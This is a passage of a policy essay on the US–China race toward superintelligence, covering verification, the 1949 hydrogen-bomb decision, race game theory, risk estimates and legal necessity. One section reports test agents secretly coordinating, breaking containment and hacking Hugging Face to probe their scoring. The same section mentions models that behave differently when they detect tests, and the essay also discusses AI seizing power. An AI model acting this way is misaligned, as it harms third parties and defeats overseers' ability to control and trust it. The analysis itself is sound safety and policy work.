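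The White House has shown little interest in working out the details of a slowdown. Trump said in September that the country would not be "putting on brakes". At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that people had to manage carefully. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that he then said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", his abbreviation for super intelligence. A president may reasonably reject a bad plan for a slowdown, but rejecting anything that would control AI before seeing the plan is harder to reconcile with a claim that no safer means exist.

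Three days later Wang published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence and calling on researchers to leave their "default path". Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, responded by demanding an urgent pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. One member's demand is weak evidence of what the incoming Democratic majority will do.

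### Whether anyone could verify an agreement

An agreement with China would answer the main objection to slowing down unilaterally. Katzke and Futerman believe such an agreement is feasible. They say a project to build superintelligence would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy, and that inspection has worked under these conditions in the past. The hardware requirements lend their view some support. A frontier training run uses many thousands of chips, which come from very few factories, and the largest data centres draw as much electricity as a city. Satellites can photograph the buildings, and inspectors could count the chips and compare them with sales records.

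The contrast with civilian AI is less convincing. Because the same chips can both train and run models, inspectors outside the building may be unable to tell which the chips are doing. They would need access to the machines' records, or chips that reported on their own use, and neither side would readily let the other so close to its most valuable technology. Rendall and colleagues, who favour cooperation, concede that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Researchers also keep finding ways to train a given model with fewer chips, so a limit that was safe when the parties signed might be useless three years later.

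Many people in Washington also believe that Beijing would cheat. In 2015 Xi promised Barack Obama that China would not steal commercial secrets through hacking. The thefts appeared to fall for a time, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. Chinese companies have since smuggled restricted chips on a large scale. The most alarming precedent is the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no system of inspection.

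Other agreements turned out better. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles while inspectors from each side watched the other. When the Soviets built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in breach of an earlier treaty, American satellites found it in 1983, long before it was finished, and Moscow eventually admitted the violation and took it down. The radar was easy to see from above, unlike the Soviets' biological weapons violation.

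China also has reasons to distrust the United States, which has left several arms-control agreements. These include the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which it left after accusing Russia of violating it. A Chinese official might doubt that any American promise would last beyond the next election.

An agreement can be worth having even if cheating is possible, provided that the other side can detect it in time. Whether it can depends heavily on how quickly a hidden project could succeed. Suppose that inspectors have an independent 50 per cent chance of detecting a secret project in each three-month period. A cheater that needs a year to gain a decisive advantage has a one in sixteen chance of escaping detection, while one that needs only three months has a one in two chance. The American advantage in computing power helps, since a country that is ahead when it discovers a violation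 has longer to respond.

Sceptics are right that nobody should rely on an unverified promise today, and the tools needed to verify an agreement to limit frontier training do not yet exist in a form that both governments would trust. But this is a reason to develop and test them, which would cost very little compared with a race and add almost no risk. Until someone has investigated the question, the absence of a working system does not prove that one is impossible.

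### The dialogue with Beijing

Unlike chip controls, an agreement is also something the United States cannot choose alone. Lazar describes a case with the same structure, in which three people each face an attacker. Acting alone, each can save himself only by killing, but together they could subdue all the attackers without killing anyone. No defender can choose the joint plan alone, but each can propose it and do his part if the others accept. For the same reason, the United States can be blamed for not making a serious offer, but not for lacking an agreement that China has refused.

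After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and the Chinese government called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November. Beijing described the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

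In November, before leaving for China, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen and that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

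The main result announced from Shenzhen came on 20 November, when Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA reports that neither government put this in a written statement. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither has explained which operations count as major or how anyone would check. The agreement resembles an understanding Joe Biden and Xi reached in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. When the presidents met, the two sides had not yet settled the details of the incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

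The two governments have announced no limits on what either may build. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead. The dialogue is therefore not yet an alternative to racing, but officials could use it to propose one.

Xi has been more welcoming in public. At Shenzhen he called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's dangers and keep it under human control, Veja reports, citing China's state news agency. Sceptics have good reason to discount this, because the country that is behind gains most from a slowdown and Xi gives up nothing by calling for cooperation. His response to a precise American proposal, with inspections that China would find inconvenient, would reveal more about his intentions than another speech. The United States has not publicly made such a proposal, and Trump's promise to oppose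 any control on AI makes it unlikely that he will.

### The hydrogen bomb decision of 1949

American officials considered a similar proposal after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some scientists and politicians wanted an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, for advice, and eight of the committee's nine members met at the end of October.

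The committee thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but all eight members opposed it. They also recommended producing more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for use on the battlefield, and thought the country could meet the Soviet threat by less terrible means.

The members disagreed about whether the American refusal should be conditional. In an annex to the report, six of them wrote that the United States should never build the weapon, because its destructive power had no natural limit and using it would mean slaughtering civilians. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote a separate annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but they tied American restraint to a proposal that the president invite other nations to pledge not to develop it. Even without inspectors, they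 argued, the United States could probably detect another country's test, and the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate if someone broke the pledge.

This carefully designed proposal assumed that Stalin might cheat and explained what would happen if he did. The United States also had a large margin of safety. By the end of 1950 it had about 300 atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union had perhaps five.

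Truman never made the offer. On 31 January 1950 he met for about seven minutes with the three officials he had asked for advice: Dean Acheson, the secretary of state; Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense; and David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Lilienthal tried to explain his doubts. According to an official who was there, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when the others said they could, he replied, "In that case, we have no choice."

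Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and he treated the answer as though it also settled what the United States should do. They could build it, but that did not show that an American bomb was the least dangerous response, or that a pledge would fail. The argument that the United States must press on with AI because other countries will do so has the same gap.

Truman may still have been right about how Stalin would respond. Acheson asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. Soviet scientists had been studying the hydrogen bomb for several years. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and pressed ahead. His account is hard to dismiss because he worked in the programme and later became a famous critic of the Soviet government.

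Sakharov's evidence suggests that the offer would probably have failed, but not that making it would have been dangerous. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, concluded in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited, watched for a Soviet test and then built its own bomb without being at a serious disadvantage. It instead tested a hydrogen device in November 1952. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller weapon that used some of the same physics, and in November 1955 it tested a true equivalent.

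The case for restraint is weaker for AI than for the hydrogen bomb in one important respect, because violations are harder to detect. A hydrogen bomb test scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, whereas a secret training run leaves no such trace. Fermi and Rabi could propose a pledge without inspectors because the debris would provide much of the evidence that inspectors would otherwise have to gather. A similar offer on AI would need chip counts, access to data centres and a lead large enough to allow for late discovery. It would be harder to design than theirs, and a government that took the danger seriously would have started work on it already.

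## When the race itself endangers every side

Mutual restraint would benefit both sides only if the race itself is dangerous. In the comparison of *p* × *H* with *q* × *K*, *q* is the amount by which a race raises the chance of a catastrophe such as a war or a loss of control. Critics think *q* is so large that even the likely winner of the race should stay out of it. Supporters reply that AI would be dangerous no matter who built it or how slowly, and that the leading country is in the best position to be careful.

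### How racing adds to the danger

Racing leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain this with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Developers know how to handle AI up to some level of capability, and they are safe while their systems stay below it. Safety research gradually raises that level. If racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of AI before a better one replaces it, so they know less when the next one arrives.

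Supporters can answer that safety research needs frontier systems. Nobody can learn everything about controlling a very capable AI by studying a weak one, and the capable one may end up doing much of the research. A year's delay therefore yields less than a year of useful safety work. But much of this research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that these tests lose most of their value if a developer can't risk stopping after a bad result. Laws, treaties and public debate also take time, and better AI does little to speed them up.

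The paper lists five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, meaning something as bad as the deaths of 100 million people:

- AI systems might seize power from people.
- Someone who controls an obedient AI might use it to seize power.
- A state might start a war to stop a rival's project.
- A series of smaller shocks might bring down institutions that could have survived any one of them.
- People might hand over so many decisions to AI, one at a time, that they can no longer take them back.

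If each of these dangers had an independent 2 per cent chance of occurring, the chance of at least one would be almost 10 per cent. The paper concedes that they are not fully independent, since an AI that reliably obeys is less likely to seize power but more useful to a dictator. Still, a perfect technical method for making AI obey would remove only the first danger.

Racing also encourages secrecy. A laboratory that fears being copied will publish less, so outside scientists and legislators cannot assess its safety claims. Racing rewards recklessness too. Rendall and colleagues describe the "unilateralist's curse": if many developers decide separately whether a system is safe enough to build, the one that most underestimates the danger builds it first. They cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, although few of these could afford a frontier training run today.

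The remaining danger is that rivals attack the project. If it threatened to make their nuclear deterrents useless, they would have a strong reason to destroy it before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to avoid an attack. Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race them. It might keep the project secret, but data centres and power lines are hard to hide. Or its rivals might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Good security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that cannot steal the results has more reason to attack.

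Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another over computers. They think the risk would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also think a race would add to the danger of any crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. This seems right. An attack is unlikely while superintelligence remains a theory, but the danger would grow at the point when developers most needed calm.

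### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the pressure to cut corners. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

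A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e*, because it matters who wins only if the AI is safe. The cut therefore raises the team's expected payoff by ε*se*/µ. It also lowers that payoff by ε/*n*, because the team wins with probability 1/*n* and then runs an extra risk of ε. The two effects balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), which is the equilibrium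 if µ is less than *en*. If µ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, each picks a safety level of one-half, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team could overtake it only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. The second team's payoff would then be a little under *s* − Δ, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it accepted defeat, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile if *se* is no larger than Δ. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/*e* without being overtaken, or complete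 safety if its lead exceeds the enmity.

This table applies the formulas to the case where µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity always makes the race safer, while adding teams usually makes it more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than recklessness (a high µ). A larger field then makes a strong team more likely to win, and strong teams take few risks.

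Surprisingly, the race in this model is safest when nobody knows how capable anyone is. Little follows from this about inspections that verify a promise between the United States and China, because the information in the model is about capabilities and the teams have no agreement to check. Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements as a way out of the equilibrium.

The percentages show that sensible teams can end up accepting an enormous risk even if none of them is malicious or mistaken. They are not forecasts, because nobody knows µ, and the risk falls as µ rises. They also show what might reduce the risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the same model to companies. A windfall clause is a promise to share extremely large profits, which should reduce enmity because a company that lost the race would lose less.

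### Models in which restraint can last

Armstrong's teams choose once and cannot stop, but teams in later models choose repeatedly. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams decide each round whether to follow safety precautions. A team that skips them moves faster but may suffer a setback, and customers who find out may refuse to use its products.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) works out when restraint is stable in a game of this kind. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes what appear to be the same rules. Two companies play for nine rounds on average, an unsafe round brings one and a half steps of progress instead of one, and the company in front at the end takes a prize. A company that is unsafe throughout runs a fixed risk of losing everything it has earned. If the choice is between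 always being safe and always being unsafe, the outcome depends on that risk:

- Below 51.5 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both companies to be unsafe.
- Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, each company does best by copying the other, so both outcomes are stable.
- Above 92.1 per cent, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe.

In this game a setback ruins only the company that took the risk, but a loss of control over AI could ruin everyone. This makes restraint harder. If a second company joining the race added little to the shared risk, a company with an unsafe rival would gain nothing by being careful, however high the risk was.

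*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) responds to Amodei's call to pace the frontier. In its model, two firms continuously choose a speed, from a complete stop to a maximum. When the chance of catastrophe is moderate, racing and pausing can both be equilibria. Pausing is easier to sustain if catastrophe is more likely, if safety research moves faster or if the firms care more about the distant future. When the firms are level, they pause if their AI is only a little beyond what is safe, but keep racing if it is far beyond. So an agreement may be easier to reach early. Safety research alone doesn't guarantee one, because racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI can.

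### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only because it fears the other will. Reassurance can therefore end a trust dilemma, while ending a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, such as by penalizing racing.

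Researchers at RAND developed the prisoner's dilemma in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Abraham, Kavner and Moon applied it to AI in another RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). How strong the temptation to race is depends on whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, and Rendall and colleagues cite this report on that question. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), Root adds existential risks that accumulate during the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

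*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a clear version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each country's security equals its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by ψ, a positive number that measures the rivalry. A country that pauses alone therefore always becomes less secure. But this measure of security doesn't include the chance of a catastrophe, so the model cannot show that countries would still be tempted to race if that chance were counted. The paper leaves it out on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a future one, but on current evidence both are in the future.

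Another way to see the problem is to put the risk of catastrophe into the payoffs. In this example, which is illustrative, the value of an outcome to a state is

(1 − *r*)(1 − *e*(1 − *w*)),

where *r* is the risk of catastrophe, *w* is the state's chance of winning, and *e* is how bad a rival's win would be, as in Armstrong's model. If there is no catastrophe, the state gets 1 for winning and 1 − *e* for losing. Let *e* be 0.5. If both states are restrained, the risk is 2 per cent and each has an even chance of winning. If both race, the risk is 20 per cent and the chances are still even. A state that races alone has an 80 per cent chance of winning. The table gives the results for two assumptions about how dangerous a lone race would be.

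| This state | Its rival | Value if a lone race carries a 12% risk | Value if it carries a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Races | Restrained | 0.792 | 0.720 |
| Restrained | Restrained | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| Races | Races | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Restrained | Races | 0.528 | 0.480 |

At a risk of 12 per cent, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both then get a payoff of 0.600 instead of the 0.735 they would get if both held back. The race becomes a trust dilemma at a risk of about 18 per cent. At 20 per cent, racing against a restrained rival is slightly worse than holding back too.

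A trust dilemma can still be very hard to escape. In the 20 per cent case, a state that holds back when its rival does gains only 0.015 over racing, while a state that holds back when its rival races loses 0.120. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the state is about 89 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. Few American officials have anything like that confidence in China.

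Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, and they use much more encouraging numbers. Each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. A lone racer gets 2, and its victim gets 0. With these payoffs, cooperation makes sense if a state thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to cooperate. This is why they say verification could work even if it were far from perfect. Their conclusion would follow if racing alone were nearly as disastrous as racing together, but they chose the payoffs to illustrate a trust dilemma rather than basing them on measurements.

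Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and lone restraint 0. They lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage may never arrive. They then say racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But racing is still as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so on these numbers a state with any doubt about its rival should race. Their case for restraint holds only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. They acknowledge that their numbers may understate the case against racing, because extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory.

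They also take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, and they argue that no rival is certain to. A state that races makes its rival more likely to race, an effect that neither their payoffs nor those in the worked example include.

A state's fear of its rival can change the game as much as the risk can. If *e* rises to 1 in the worked example, even a lone race with a 20 per cent risk becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If *e* falls to 0.2 and a lone race carries a 12 per cent risk, restraint is better whatever the rival does. Anyone who says that the race is or isn't a prisoner's dilemma is therefore making a claim about quantities that nobody has measured. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is right to treat the label as needing an argument. Each side will act on its beliefs about these quantities, so the two governments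 have good reason to share evidence about the risks.

### The internal critique

Katzke and Futerman's main argument against the race starts from the assumptions behind it. A superintelligence that could overwhelm a great power's armed forces could also overwhelm those of its makers if they could not control it. And if it had to improve in a sudden leap to stay ahead of every rival, its makers would have little time to learn to control it, and methods that had worked on earlier systems might fail. The assumptions that imply winning would be decisive therefore also imply that a loss of control would be deadlier and more likely, though Katzke and Futerman don't estimate its probability.

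A decisive system need not be hard to control or fatal to its owner. A state could keep a superintelligence in a sealed building and have it design weapons that people would then build and use. But a state in a hurry would struggle to use it so safely. Katzke and Futerman expect states to want systems that act on their own, since much of the military value lies in that. A state that checked every design carefully would also give up some of the speed that was supposed to make it unbeatable.

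If the advantage built up gradually, as a supporter could instead argue, rivals would have time to keep up or interfere. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might depend on being many steps ahead, for example at level 30 while a rival is at level 15, rather than on reaching any one level first. Getting that far ahead would be difficult while rivals could steal or imitate each step.

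The argument for racing works best if AI improves fast enough to outrun China but slowly enough for its makers to stay in control. This pace is possible, but supporters need evidence that it is likely, and evidence that AI will soon improve explosively counts partly against it. Loss of control also reduces the benefit of racing, because a government that has lost control of its AI has not gained an advantage over anyone.

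### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner drew a different conclusion from these dangers. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can give up part of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment. Clayton's claim that the United States could address the risks of AI better from first place is a short version of the same argument.

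Armstrong's model partly supports it. When all the teams' capabilities are public, doubling the leader's lead doubles its safety level, until it reaches complete safety. But the leader's safety level also depends on the runner-up's enmity rather than its own, because the runner-up decides whether to gamble on overtaking. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6 if the runner-up's enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if it is 1. A country that promises to dominate its rival permanently will raise the rival's enmity and so get less safety from the same lead.

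Racing is also a doubtful way to gain time for safety research. Suppose the United States would reach a dangerous level of AI in four years at its present pace, and China seven months later. American researchers would have four years and seven months to learn how to make such a system safe, if their government was willing to wait until China was about to catch up. If the United States doubled its pace, it would reach that level in two years and could study the system for longer, but the total would still be four years and seven months because China would arrive at the same time.

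Moving more of the time available for safety research to the end could be valuable, because researchers learn most from the systems they need to control. But racing could bring China's arrival forward, since China might copy or steal American models, or speed up out of fear. If China arrived a year earlier as a result, American researchers would lose a year. Chip controls, by contrast, delay China and so lengthen the time available for safety.

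Aschenbrenner's plan also requires a government that has raced for years to stop at the right moment, with its rival close behind. Discouragingly, Qian had trouble finding anyone in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough. Rendall and colleagues add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended.

Aschenbrenner hoped that the United States would use its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues point out that this plan assumes China would not attack first. It also assumes that the United States could then intimidate Beijing into accepting it, or disarm China and overthrow its government without unacceptable losses.

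Supporters are right that a country with no lead can't slow down alone without being overtaken. That is a good reason for the United States to protect the lead it already has and to be willing to use it to slow down, but it does not show that a faster race would make the lead safer.

### How large the risk is

Nobody can measure the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the figures are judgements, and they differ widely. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. Rendall and colleagues report that 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI appearing by 2043.

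The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament produced lower estimates. Its AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Its superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting political and economic events, gave 0.38 per cent. At the other extreme, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey and the tournament both predate AI agents that can work for hours without supervision, and the respondents might answer differently now.

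In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate an American national project to develop advanced AI as high-risk for loss of control, war and permanent bad government, and low-risk for misuse by criminals or terrorists. They rate a coordinated halt as low-risk for all of these except permanent bad government, which they rate as medium-risk. The ratings are their own judgements, and they work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt.

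Barnett and Scher's comparison partly helps supporters of public spending, because it rates the risk of losing control as high under both the national project and today's lightly regulated commercial competition. It rates the national project worse only on war and bad government, and better on misuse. In their view, private companies are already running most of the risk of losing control.

This matters because *q* is the risk that the spending adds, not the total risk from AI. If the AI Arsenal is too small to change who leads, it may also be too small to add much danger. In the earlier example, the spending lowered the chance of Chinese domination by one percentage point, so it was allowed to add at most one point to the risk of losing control. If the existing risk is 5 per cent, the spending would reach that limit if it raised the risk by a fifth. If the superforecasters are right, the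 spending could double the risk and stay well below the limit.

But supporters who adopt the superforecasters' estimate cannot leave everything else unchanged. People who think AI is very unlikely to overpower humanity often think so because they expect it to develop slowly or remain limited. Those people should also doubt that AI will give China a decisive advantage, which makes *p* smaller as well.

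### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI, described the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

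Rendall and colleagues cite this case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, the score that developers use to train them. It is strong evidence that a leading laboratory can fail to contain its agents and take a week to find out, which counts against the assumption that an American lead would automatically be in safe hands. OpenAI's agents also broke into government websites this year, so the attack was not an isolated accident.

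METR concluded that the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring worked, so it does not show that these agents were seeking power. The agents were already taking part in a hacking exercise, which makes an attack less surprising than it would be from an AI asked to book a flight. OpenAI contained them once it found out. Nobody has shown that rivalry with China caused the failure, and OpenAI's closest competitors are American. A more capable system might behave better or worse.

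Rendall and colleagues also report that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes good behaviour harder to confirm. Their sources include OpenAI's own documentation for its GPT-6 Astra model. An AI that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still be dangerous in use. Laboratories under pressure to release their next model will be tempted to accept reassuring test results.

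### Better dead than red

Some Cold War Americans said they would rather be dead than red, meaning communist. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind. A person may reasonably prefer death to life under a tyrant and risk their own life accordingly, but an official who takes that gamble with AI also risks the lives of everyone who does not share that preference.

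Armstrong and colleagues leave out of their model any team that thinks a rival's victory is worse than a disaster. If such a team expected to lose, it would welcome a higher chance of disaster, because that would at least stop its rival from winning. Hardly anyone openly defends welcoming that risk, but doing so follows from taking literally the slogan that a rival's victory is worse than a disaster.

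The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. In 1942 some scientists preparing to build the atomic bomb worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote Compton's opinion that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". According to the novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, he would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million; a 10 per cent risk is more than 30,000 times as large.

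Compton's rule is too strict if it means that no danger could justify even a small risk of extinction. Refusing to act can carry such a risk too, so a policy has to be compared with what would happen without it. If China were about to build an uncontrollable superintelligence, for example, an American project that prevented this might reduce the risk of extinction.

Katzke and Futerman describe such a choice. The United States thinks that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it doesn't, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, and that the result will be either a loss of control or Chinese domination. A state that considers both results equally bad will build it. If a Chinese system would also have a 10 per cent chance of escaping control, the United States raises the chance of a loss of control from 2 to 10 per cent by building,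 and removes an 18 per cent chance of Chinese domination. That is proportionate only if a loss of control would be less than two and a quarter times as bad as domination.

If losing control of AI meant extinction, it would very probably be worse than life under a dictatorship, because it would kill everyone and prevent all future lives. People living under terrible governments still have friends, children and work they care about, and most try hard to stay alive. Dictatorships also change, and the Soviet Union was far less murderous in 1960 than in 1937.

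The strongest counterargument is that an AI-enforced dictatorship might never change or end, and might torture people on a vast scale. Such a future could be as bad as extinction, or worse. But a supporter of racing would have to show that a Chinese victory would probably lead to this. China today is a repressive state in which most people lead ordinary lives. A permanent version of it would be a disaster, but still much better than extinction.

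A judgment of proportionality also has to include harm to people who take no part in the rivalry. In the first version of the worked example, a state that races alone against a restrained rival raises its own value by 0.057, from 0.735 to 0.792. For someone in Kenya who doesn't care which country wins, only the risk of catastrophe matters. That risk rises from 2 to 12 per cent, so their value falls by 0.100, from 0.98 to 0.88.

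Some bystanders care who wins. People in Taiwan or Japan may fear a Chinese victory as much as Americans do, in which case they would share the gain. In this example, a bystander who is content with an American victory benefits from the race if a Chinese victory would be nearly a third as bad for them as a catastrophe. Some people in Brazil or Kenya may think it would be that bad, but others may fear American dominance just as much, and nobody has asked them. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people who have no say over their government's AI policy would also face the higher risk.

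The figures in these comparisons are so uncertain that an official could make almost any policy look proportionate by choosing them carefully. Like the Iraq war planners whom Walzer criticised, a government that assumes the worst about China and the best about its own laboratories is putting other people at risk through its optimism. If it treats a 5 per cent chance of Chinese domination as intolerable, it should be at least as alarmed by a 5 per cent chance of losing control of AI.

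## Emergencies that a state helps to create

Rivals in a race react to each other, so some of the danger that American officials cite when they ask for money may come from their own government's words and actions. Helping to remove the alternatives weakens a party's plea of necessity, and lawyers have worked out in some detail by how much.

### Article 25

A state that breaks an international obligation can sometimes answer that it had to. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the terms of this plea in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility. The UN General Assembly only "took note" of the articles, so they are not a treaty, but international courts generally treat Article 25 as existing law. A state has to meet all of these conditions:

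- An essential interest must be in grave and imminent peril.
- Breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect that interest. The Commission's commentary rules out the plea if a lawful alternative exists, even a more expensive or less convenient one.
- The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of the other states concerned, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation must not itself exclude the plea, as some of the laws of war do.
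- The state must not have contributed to the emergency. According to the commentary, only a substantial contribution counts, not an incidental one.

In an article on pandemics, Diamond traces the last condition to a general principle that lawyers usually state as "nobody may profit from their own wrong". Pandemics are a hard case because almost every government makes mistakes that help a virus to spread, so a strict reading would deny the plea to all of them.

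The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) also include a rule on distress, for cases such as a captain who enters forbidden waters in a storm to save his crew. A state cannot plead distress if its own conduct caused the situation, alone or in combination with other factors, or if the act is likely to create "a comparable or greater peril". Critics say that racing to superintelligence is likely to create such a peril.

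These rules apply only to a state that has broken a legal obligation. No treaty bars the United States from funding frontier AI, so Article 25 neither permits nor prohibits the AI Arsenal. Article 25 is still a useful model of the moral question, because judges have had to decide whether real governments met its conditions.

### The Danube dams and the Argentine crisis

The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build dams and locks on the Danube. In May 1989 Hungary stopped work on its dam at Nagymaros, fearing damage to the environment and Budapest's drinking water, and it later abandoned the project. When Czechoslovakia objected, Hungary pleaded ecological necessity.

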